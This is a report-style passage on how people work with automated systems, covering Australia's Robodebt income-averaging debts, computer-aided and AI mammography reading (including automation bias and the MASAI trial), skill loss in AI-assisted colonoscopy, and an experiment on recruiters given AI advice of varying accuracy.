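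The finding is also weak evidence about the system's record elsewhere. NHTSA has a separate investigation into crashes in which Tesla's software failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, and it could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The Katy crash may still enter the official count for partial automation, because NHTSA's rule covers any fatal crash in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, even if the driver had overridden it before impact.

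## Australia's automated welfare debts (Robodebt)

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The software estimated what people had earned while on benefit, and those who couldn't disprove the estimate received a bill. Unlike an autopilot or a hands-free car, the system had no operator assigned to watch it and take over. The government has since admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on these estimates.

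### What staff did before 2015

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on their income each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits agency. The tax office holds a separate record of what employers paid each person over the year. Well before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two records by computer. A mismatch could mean that someone had under-reported their wages but did not prove it, so the department treated it as a reason to look further.

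Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of these files a year, focusing on those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient, and get payslips or other records from the recipient or the employer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, compared this practice with what replaced it, in passages reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income over several fortnights, but only in limited circumstances, and often because the recipient agreed that the average matched their real earnings.

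It is harder to establish how often the officers got a debt wrong. Their results also had an advantage, because they worked only on the most suspicious files.

### How the software calculated a debt

Justice Murphy described how the system worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment approving the settlement of a class action against the government. The software compared a person's income in the tax records with the income they had reported to Centrelink. If the two differed, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a certain date. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software spread the income in the tax records evenly over the fortnights under review, a method called income averaging. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded an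 overpayment and could add a 10 percent penalty.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income during that time. The tax office has a single income figure for her year, $26,000. If her employer's record doesn't show that she left halfway through, the software divides the total by 26 and assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is $550 a fortnight, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and that it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

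| Each fortnight | First half, working | Second half, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | $550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | none | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | did not claim | $100 |
| False overpayment | none | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty, and she owes nothing.

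Suppose a man has the same job for the same half of the year, but claims benefit while he is working and hides his wages. He was not entitled to any of the 13 payments of $550 he received, so he owes $7,150. The software also assigns him $1,000 a fortnight and calculates a debt of $5,850. It bills the honest and dishonest claimants the same amount because an annual total does not show when the wages were paid.

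Averaging gives the right answer for people whose earnings were steady throughout the period, so the software could handle the ordinary case. But steady earnings are much less common among people on benefits than in the general workforce. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student might live on benefit until the end of the course and then start a full-time job in the same tax year. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the share of unusual cases was large, and the software got these cases wrong.

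### From 20,000 reviews a year to more than a million in all

The scheme began with some 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later added five more years. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 in a programme that started in early 2017, and 247,459 in one that started in October 2018. In total, that is about 1.15 million reviews in under five years, more than ten times the manual rate.

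The department had assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant a similar number of debts. But the Royal Commission thought that officers had probably already found most of the real overpayments in the 20,000 or so files they had reviewed for each year. The software was therefore increasingly likely to examine people who owed nothing as it worked through the remaining files.

The department went ahead even though a pilot had already exposed the problem. According to the report extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the pilot's results implied that 60 percent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

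The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each (all sums are in Australian dollars). It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them by cutting their current benefits, taking their tax refunds or sending debt collectors. These totals count debts that had no legal basis, even where the person did owe money. For some people, the department later recalculated the debt from better information and reached a figure at least as high as the amount it had already collected. About 202,000 of the 648,000 members of the class action could not share in the 2021 settlement, mostly because their debts were based on payslips and bank statements rather than averaged income. Comparing tax and benefit records did help find some real overpayments when somebody supplied the actual dates and amounts.

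### One wrong rule in every case

A tired compliance officer might misread one payslip and get the next twenty right. A second officer or a tribunal can correct such scattered mistakes one at a time. When a rule is wrong, it produces the same kind of error in every case that meets its conditions, even if the computer does the arithmetic correctly. Doing more reviews doesn't make these errors cancel out, and it leaves less time to examine each case.

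One advantage of a shared error is that finding it in one case reveals it in all of them. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging as a basis for debts about 29 times by the end of May 2017. The department neither changed the rule nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question. As Murphy observed, doing either could have avoided much of the hardship.

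The scheme also shifted most of the work of correcting errors to the people who received the letters. Previously, an officer had to find evidence of a debt, but now the recipient had to find evidence against it, sometimes from five-year-old payslips that nobody had told them to keep. Failing to reply counted against them, even if the letter had gone to an old address or a former employer had closed.

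In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. A summary of her complaint listed several faults besides averaging, including that the system counted some income twice when it misidentified an employer and included income that it should have left out. According to the summary, officers were also not allowed to check the software's results against evidence a person had already supplied. Better training or closer attention would have helped little under that instruction. This is an example of the route to failure, of the two described at the start, in which automation causes harm even when the people around it are alert.

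### Refunds and settlements

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Two months later, in a test case brought by a woman named Amato, the government agreed to a court declaration that her debt was invalid. It then promised to cancel the other debts based on averaging and refund the money it had collected on them.

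Under Murphy's 2021 declaration, a debt was invalid where the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. That leaves room for averaging when there is reason to think the earnings were steady. Compliance officers had been judging whether there was such a reason, which the software could not do.

The 2021 settlement added $112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents about what officials had known, and two members of the class action used them to challenge the settlement. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach approved a new settlement worth up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier payments (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Of this, $475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative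 costs. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

About 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, according to SBS. Those from whom the government took money can choose a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss, while others must show that the debt harmed them to receive $1,000. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment instead. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. The settlement also covers some bereaved relatives and partners because, as Beach noted, many documented deaths are connected with Robodebt demands.

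### Unlawful policy or failed automation?

Robodebt can be seen as an unlawful policy that happened to run on a computer. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful. The March 2015 proposal to Cabinet ministers did not mention averaging and claimed that the method of assessing income would not change.

Some of this was deliberate deception, which better software would not have prevented. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and that in 2017 another intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people and concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to refer either official for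 prosecution. The Ombudsman decided in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully, and about four in five of the reviews belong to phases that began that year or later.

This objection is right about why the scheme started and lasted so long, but a lawful debt can still be false. If Parliament had changed the law in 2015 to allow averaging, the woman in the example would have legally owed a debt based on income she never received.

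The policy also depended on the automation. The Royal Commission found that keeping staff out of the process was critical to the savings the government had predicted. Doing 1.15 million reviews by the old method would have required many times more officers, and each could have noticed a gap in somebody's employment. Officers had averaged incomes for years without producing hundreds of thousands of false debts, because they chose when to do it. Officials chose and defended the wrong rule, and the software applied it to 433,000 people without anyone having to open their files first.

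The objection limits what Robodebt can prove about Norman's claim. If the department had acted on its own pilot, it would probably have stopped after a small number of false debts. The final total therefore reflects both bad software and managers who ignored warnings.

### What payroll data would fix

A system with better data would use payroll records for each pay period instead of one figure for the year. In the example, those records would show $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing afterwards, so the system would find no mismatch and send no letter. It would also detect the man who hid his wages and correctly calculate his debt as $7,150. This would remove the main error for most people with a single employer who pays them fortnightly.

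Other errors would remain on a smaller scale. A monthly salary would still have to be averaged across fortnights, so if someone started work halfway through a month, the software could assign some of her pay to a fortnight when she was unemployed. It would also be unclear whether a lump sum of back pay belongs to the fortnight when she received it or to the earlier ones when she did the work. Payroll records would leave out income from self-employment, and the system could still count an employer twice or include payments that it should ignore. Payroll records also wouldn't help with past years for which only annual totals exist.

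Better data would also leave the burden of proof on welfare recipients, where Robodebt put it, unless the government changed that separately. A fully capable system would have to detect when its records could not settle a case, get the missing information from the employer, and wait for it before demanding money. The alternative is to automate less, as the department did before 2015, when the computer flagged mismatches and an officer decided what they meant. That is slower and costs more per file, but the agency claiming the debt pays for the checking.

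The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions, and a body with the power to audit those decisions. Review alone was not enough in Robodebt, because the rule stayed in use even after people won their cases at the tribunal. The Commission also recommended that agencies publish their algorithms and business rules so that independent experts could examine them. This might have been the most useful safeguard for Robodebt, because anyone who knew the rule could have found the fault by applying it by hand to one person who worked for half the year.

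## Computer aids in reading medical images

In breast screening, a radiologist usually looks at every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), whatever software is in use, whereas Robodebt's software billed people before anyone had opened their files. Radiologists have done this work unaided, then with weak detection software from about 1998, and more recently with modern AI. No single study compares all three, but researchers have studied each on a large scale, counting the cancers that radiologists found and missed.

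### Readers without software

A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader correctly clears. Screening finds cancer in about 5 women in 1,000. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the job as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of the disease. Like a driver who supervises a reliable car, readers have the problem of watching for something that rarely appears.

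Interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a clear screening result and before the next screening, make up around 30 percent of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Many are not the reader's fault, because the tumour grew quickly or did not show on the X-ray. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of the women. If both figures hold generally, readers overlook visible signs in roughly a tenth of all cancers in screened women, although signs are easier to see once you know they are there.

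Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently to reduce errors. Even so, the German programme detected only about 70 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Most American practices use one reader because a second costs too much. The manual baseline therefore differs between countries, and one reader who improves with software may still do worse than two readers without it.

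### The first detection software

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places on a mammogram. The radiologist looks at each mark and decides whether the woman needs more tests. American hospitals adopted it quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74 percent of Medicare screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

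Early evidence came mostly from selected sets of mammograms, on which the software marked a high share of the cancers. In 2007, Joshua Fenton's team reported that the software had not improved accuracy in ordinary practice, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. The team had records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states, and seven of those facilities installed the software between 1998 and 2002. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software to 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009.

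| | Fenton's seven facilities, before → after | Lehman and colleagues, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% → 84.0% | 87.3% → 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 → 132 | 91 → 87 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 → 4.20 | 4.10 → 4.06 |
| Of these, cancers still confined to the milk ducts | 1.17 → 1.57 | 0.95 → 1.19 |

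In the earlier study, false alarms clearly increased, and biopsies rose by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional cancer found, about 157 women would be recalled and 15 would have a biopsy. That additional cancer might be confined to the milk ducts, and such cancers tend to be much less aggressive.

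Lehman and colleagues found neither the extra recalls nor a benefit. They also compared the results of 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software, which removes differences in skill between readers. Those radiologists caught 89.6 percent of cancers without it and 83.3 percent with it. This is the most worrying result in either study, but Lehman and colleagues warned against relying on it, since it comes from a subgroup, and radiologists may have used the software more on difficult mammograms.

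Other studies had results more favourable to the software. AuntMinnie describes an analysis by a radiologist named Gromet, who found that a single reader caught more cancers with it and recalled only a few more women. A randomised British trial published in 2008, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers without it. A larger American follow-up, summarised by NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms and found a smaller rise in recalls than Fenton's team had, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, with no change in sensitivity.

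Together, these studies show that for more than a decade, American insurers paid for software that brought little or no benefit in ordinary practice. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at over $400 million a year. The studies don't establish that the software was worse than no software.

### Two thousand false marks

The number of false marks helps to explain why software that could find cancers did not help radiologists find more of them. Lehman and colleagues started from the most optimistic view, that the software raises sensitivity by about a fifth. In 1,000 women, it would then find one cancer that the reader would have missed, while making between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

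Suppose that five of the 1,000 women have a visible cancer, that a reader working alone would find four, and that the software marks four. The table shows one way these could overlap, using the lower figure for false marks.

| On the mammograms of 1,000 women | Number |
|---|---|
| False marks | 2,000 |
| Marks on cancers the reader would have found anyway | 3 |
| Marks on cancers the reader would have missed | 1 |
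| Cancers without a mark, which the reader would have found alone | 1 |

A reader who dismisses every mark is right 99.8 percent of the time. Only about one mark in 2,000 helps her, by pointing to a cancer she would have taken for normal tissue, and that mark probably looks much like the false ones. After some months, she has seen thousands of marks on normal tissue and perhaps one or two that led her to correct a reading.

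A radiologist can't safely take the marks more seriously either. If the radiologist acted on just one false mark in 65, each in a different woman, recalls would rise by about 31 per 1,000 women, the increase Fenton's team observed.

Nearly every unmarked area of a mammogram is normal, so the reader also learns from experience that unmarked areas are safe. If she therefore misses the one unmarked cancer, which she would have found alone, she finds four cancers with the software. That is the same number as without it, even if she makes good use of the one helpful mark.

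Lehman and colleagues cite some direct evidence of this from a large experiment by Stephen Taplin and others. Radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. This applied to lesions without calcium deposits, which the software was worse at detecting.

A smaller experiment shows how poorly the marks separated cancer from healthy tissue. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 older mammograms that had all received a clear result, including 31 from women who later developed interval cancers. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31, but it put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer. With its help, the radiologists identified cancer in 42 percent of their readings of the cancer cases, up from 32 percent, but they also recalled 24 percent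 of the women without cancer, up from 17 percent.

The later of the two American studies found no extra recalls, unlike the earlier one. Digital images, newer software or different facilities could explain the difference. Radiologists may also have followed up the marks at first and then learned to ignore them, but two findings weigh against this. Fenton's team saw no change in the effect over the months after a facility installed the software, and leaving out each radiologist's first year made no difference to Lehman and colleagues' results.

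### When the advice is wrong

Besides marking a place, newer programs can suggest a rating for the whole mammogram. Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS, on which, for example, 1 means normal, 3 probably benign and 5 highly suggestive of cancer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a suggested rating is wrong.

Researchers told 27 radiologists that an AI system would help them read 50 mammograms, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. For the next 40, the researchers deliberately included 12 wrong suggestions.

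| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column approximates how often readers caught the machine's errors, since a reader who gave the correct rating had rejected the wrong suggestion. Even the most experienced group caught fewer than half. Experience helped, particularly when the suggested category was too high. In those cases, inexperienced readers were significantly more likely to follow the suggestion than either of the other groups.

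These figures don't show how the aid compares with manual reading, because every reading came with a suggestion. Some of the gap between the columns must come from correct suggestions that helped. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60 percent of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, correct suggestions would have added 20 percentage points and wrong ones taken away 40. The aid would then help overall as long as fewer than a third of its suggestions were wrong. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision.

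*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, adds that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that experienced radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but not how often it causes harm in a screening clinic.

Two smaller experiments did include readings without the aid. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experience therefore seems to have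 protected them completely, unlike in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. But each group had so few readers that a repeat of the aneurysm experiment could easily give a different result.

In the other experiment, Sánchez reports, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. This supports the explanation for why readers missed unmarked cancers with the old software. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so readers in a clinic would encounter such errors much less often.

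The effect may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. In another experiment, with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned worse than those who did not. That trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little or not at all. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that showing readers how probable each AI output is, or making them feel accountable for their decisions, might reduce the bias.

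### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial found that AI did more good than harm in a real screening programme, contrary to what the evidence so far might suggest. The trial randomly assigned women in Sweden's public screening programme to either the usual two readers or reading supported by AI, and analysed the results for 105,934 of them.

The AI, a commercial program called Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also supported the radiologists' decisions as they read. Sánchez reports the main results, including those of the completed trial.

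| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The old software had done little more than give radiologists more marks to check. Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers (95 percent interval 9 to 51), while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5 percent in each group had a false alarm.

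The rate of interval cancers matters most for safety, because it would have risen if radiologists had relied on low AI scores and missed cancers that two readers would have caught. It did not rise measurably. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not unacceptably worse with AI, and it did, but it can't show that AI reduced the rate. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), although the researchers reported these counts only as descriptive results.

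The benefit of finding the extra cancers is harder to judge. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening or later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding, because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones.

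*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the benefit is probably real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging because invasive cancers are more likely to be dangerous than those confined to the ducts. But cancers that grow too slowly to matter would also tend to be small and not to have spread. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so nobody knows yet whether it saved lives.

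### What the Swedish workflow changed

Transpara is only partially capable in the sense used here. In the retrospective study of its versions, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 percent of screen-detected cancers but to only 45 percent of interval cancers. Some interval cancers were invisible at the time, but a system that puts more than half of them in the lower categories can't work without a reader. MASAI is therefore the best counter-example so far to the claim that partial automation is the worst arrangement.

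Part of the explanation is that radiologists still interpreted every mammogram, and the AI determined only how many of them read each one. Even when the AI gave a cancer a low score, a radiologist had a chance to find it. Radiologists also kept reading the images themselves, so they had less opportunity to become disengaged than a driver in a hands-free car.

The scores also directed radiologists' attention better than the marks had. If workload counts readings, the 44 percent fall implies that about one examination in nine had two readers. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find and that 87 percent of these cancers score 10. Then about one in 27 of the examinations with two readers would contain a cancer, compared with one in more than a thousand of the rest and one in 200 of all examinations. A score of 10 gives a radiologist a good reason to look hard, and most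 of the time no warning interrupts her. The old software, by contrast, marked four out of five healthy mammograms in the experiment with 19 readers.

There was also time to correct the AI's mistakes. The radiologist could study the image for as long as she needed, and a wrong decision to recall somebody led to more tests before any treatment. On Flight 447 or Interstate 10, the person had to notice a failure and respond within seconds.

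MASAI changed both the workflow and the software, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from each. The British trial of 2008 provides some evidence that this workflow matters, because even the old software did reasonably well there when it replaced a second reader. In American practice, it was added to a single reader and brought no clear benefit. Separating the two explanations would require running the Swedish workflow with a weaker program, or giving Transpara to single readers without using it to sort the examinations. MASAI also tested only one AI system in one country, although two non-randomised studies described in the European position paper found similar increases in detection, of 17 and 18 percent.

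A different workflow removes automation bias more directly. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so they could not lean on its judgement. The AI acted as an independent third reader. If its score was high enough, the examination went to a conference of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than ordinary double reading. However, every examination still needs two readers.

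### AI alone or AI with a reader

AI that is good enough to sort mammograms might also be good enough to read some of them alone. In the retrospective study of Transpara's versions, the newer version had an accuracy of 0.928, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen examination with cancer gets a higher score than one without, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. Two competing programs scored 0.928 and 0.921 on data from the Norwegian screening programme. Because the results were similar, the researchers suspect that AI reading alone may be near its limit, and that the remaining problem is how to combine it with radiologists.

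Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so, even though they were accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes in using the AI's predictions. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, which is the reverse of automation bias. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the radiologist and the AI each raise it to 80 percent after seeing the same shadow. The combined probability would be 94 percent if these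 were independent pieces of evidence, but it is still 80 percent if both opinions rest entirely on that shadow.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training or better design can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. The AI could take cases where its prediction is nearly certain, since a radiologist who gives the prediction too little weight might override a correct answer. The radiologist could take cases where the prediction is uncertain and the patient's history matters. MASAI followed part of this advice by using AI to decide where people should spend their time, but it still had a person read every case.

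Sánchez describes a trial outside medical imaging in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Their median scores were 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so most of its advantage was lost when physicians used it. The trial did not measure why they gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. Written cases also leave out much of the work of seeing a patient, such as gathering the information that the case provides.

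Doctors already let a machine make the diagnosis for a few narrow tasks. Sánchez cites a trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage without a specialist checking its result at the time. It detected 87.2 percent of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the people without the disease. Of the systems in these studies, this one comes closest to being fully capable, but it still missed about one case in eight. Whether that is good enough depends on how many cases an eye specialist would miss and how many of these people would otherwise have had no eye examination.

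### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Even an aid that clearly helps doctors might make them worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy raises the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma. Sánchez reports two randomised trials of such systems. The share rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one trial, with 685 patients, and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in the other, with 1,058 patients. Most of the additional adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured how many people later developed cancer.

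In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had been using one. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had measured.

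This is better evidence of decline than Casner and colleagues had for airline pilots, because it compares the same group of people before and after. But nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods. As Sánchez points out, the patients may have differed, or the season or some other change at the centres may have affected the results. The patients are a particular concern because, once a centre has AI, its staff may use it for some kinds of patient and not for others, and patients examined without it could have fewer adenomas to find. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, reports that the published paper has since been corrected and that other researchers have disputed in print that AI caused the fall.

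Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each doctor developed over more than two thousand procedures. If the fall is real, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the machine to highlight something, and might recover within a few weeks of working without it. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use the AI or not, test them all without it, and test them again after a period of ordinary practice.

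Bauer uses the Polish figures in a mathematical model of how experts keep their skills. In the model, doctors learn only when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI gives them fewer chances to learn, and they must work through a larger share of cases themselves to stay competent. With an assumed failure rate of 10 percent, radiologists would need to work through 92 percent of cases themselves. This trend is consistent with Bainbridge's warning that better automation requires more investment in the operator. The 92 percent figure is unreliable, however, because radiologists can also learn from cases that the AI gets right, especially if they form their own opinion before seeing its answer.

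Even if the Polish result is entirely correct, doctors shouldn't necessarily avoid the AI. Suppose it raises detection by 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, as in the two trials, and its regular use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Doctors would then find adenomas in more patients overall if they used it in more than about 30 to 40 percent of examinations. The patients who lose are those whose doctor has come to rely on the system but examines them without it, because the clinic doesn't have it or it isn't working that day.

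## Recruiters and consultants working with AI advice

Most of the studies of doctors compare one AI system with none. To test whether people do worse with a middling system than with a poor or an excellent one, a researcher has to vary the system's quality and keep its role the same. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a management researcher at Harvard Business School, did this with professional recruiters. He later helped run an experiment that gave management consultants a language model, with one set of tasks that suited it and another that didn't.

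### Four grades of advice

For the experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each at their usual rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from the records of people who took an international test of adult skills, so he knew their maths scores and could mark every decision right or wrong. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, so he could also measure how much they looked at and for how long.

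Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI advisers, which were right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time. Software engineers had written the algorithms behind the two weaker advisers for an earlier study. The best one simply reported the true answer. The recruiters knew how accurate their adviser was, and they got feedback on their first 12 applications. The results below cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for recruiters with AI are the average for recruiters without it plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

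| AI adviser | Recruiters' decisions that were right | Accuracy score out of 10, counting confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.1 | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.4 | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 84.8% | 7.8 | 19 |

The paper is well known for reporting, on weak evidence, that recruiters did worse with the 85 percent adviser than with the 75 percent one. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). On the score that also counts recruiters' confidence, the p value is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls.

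Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that even this difference would appear if the experiment were repeated. He points out that, besides the different percentages, the instructions described the better adviser as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the recruiters may have been reacting to the wording. Collins also quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick as saying that recruiters with the better AI did worse than recruiters with none. In Dell'Acqua's own estimates, they did slightly better.

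This experiment tests Norman's claim more directly than most experiments on automation. Recruiters made the most errors with no AI, so intermediate advice was not the worst arrangement. Performance may dip slightly between 75 and 85 percent, but the experiment was too small to establish this. The recruiters' instructions also stated that the advisers' mistakes concerned candidates who were close calls. The experiment therefore tested advice that is sometimes slightly off, rather than a machine that treats a strange case as normal.

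### The cost of paying attention

Dell'Acqua attributes his result to the effort of checking. A recruiter can study an application or accept the advice, and studying is worth the effort only when the advice is fairly likely to be wrong. As the advice improves, even a diligent and sensible recruiter has less reason to check it, so she catches a smaller share of the errors that remain.

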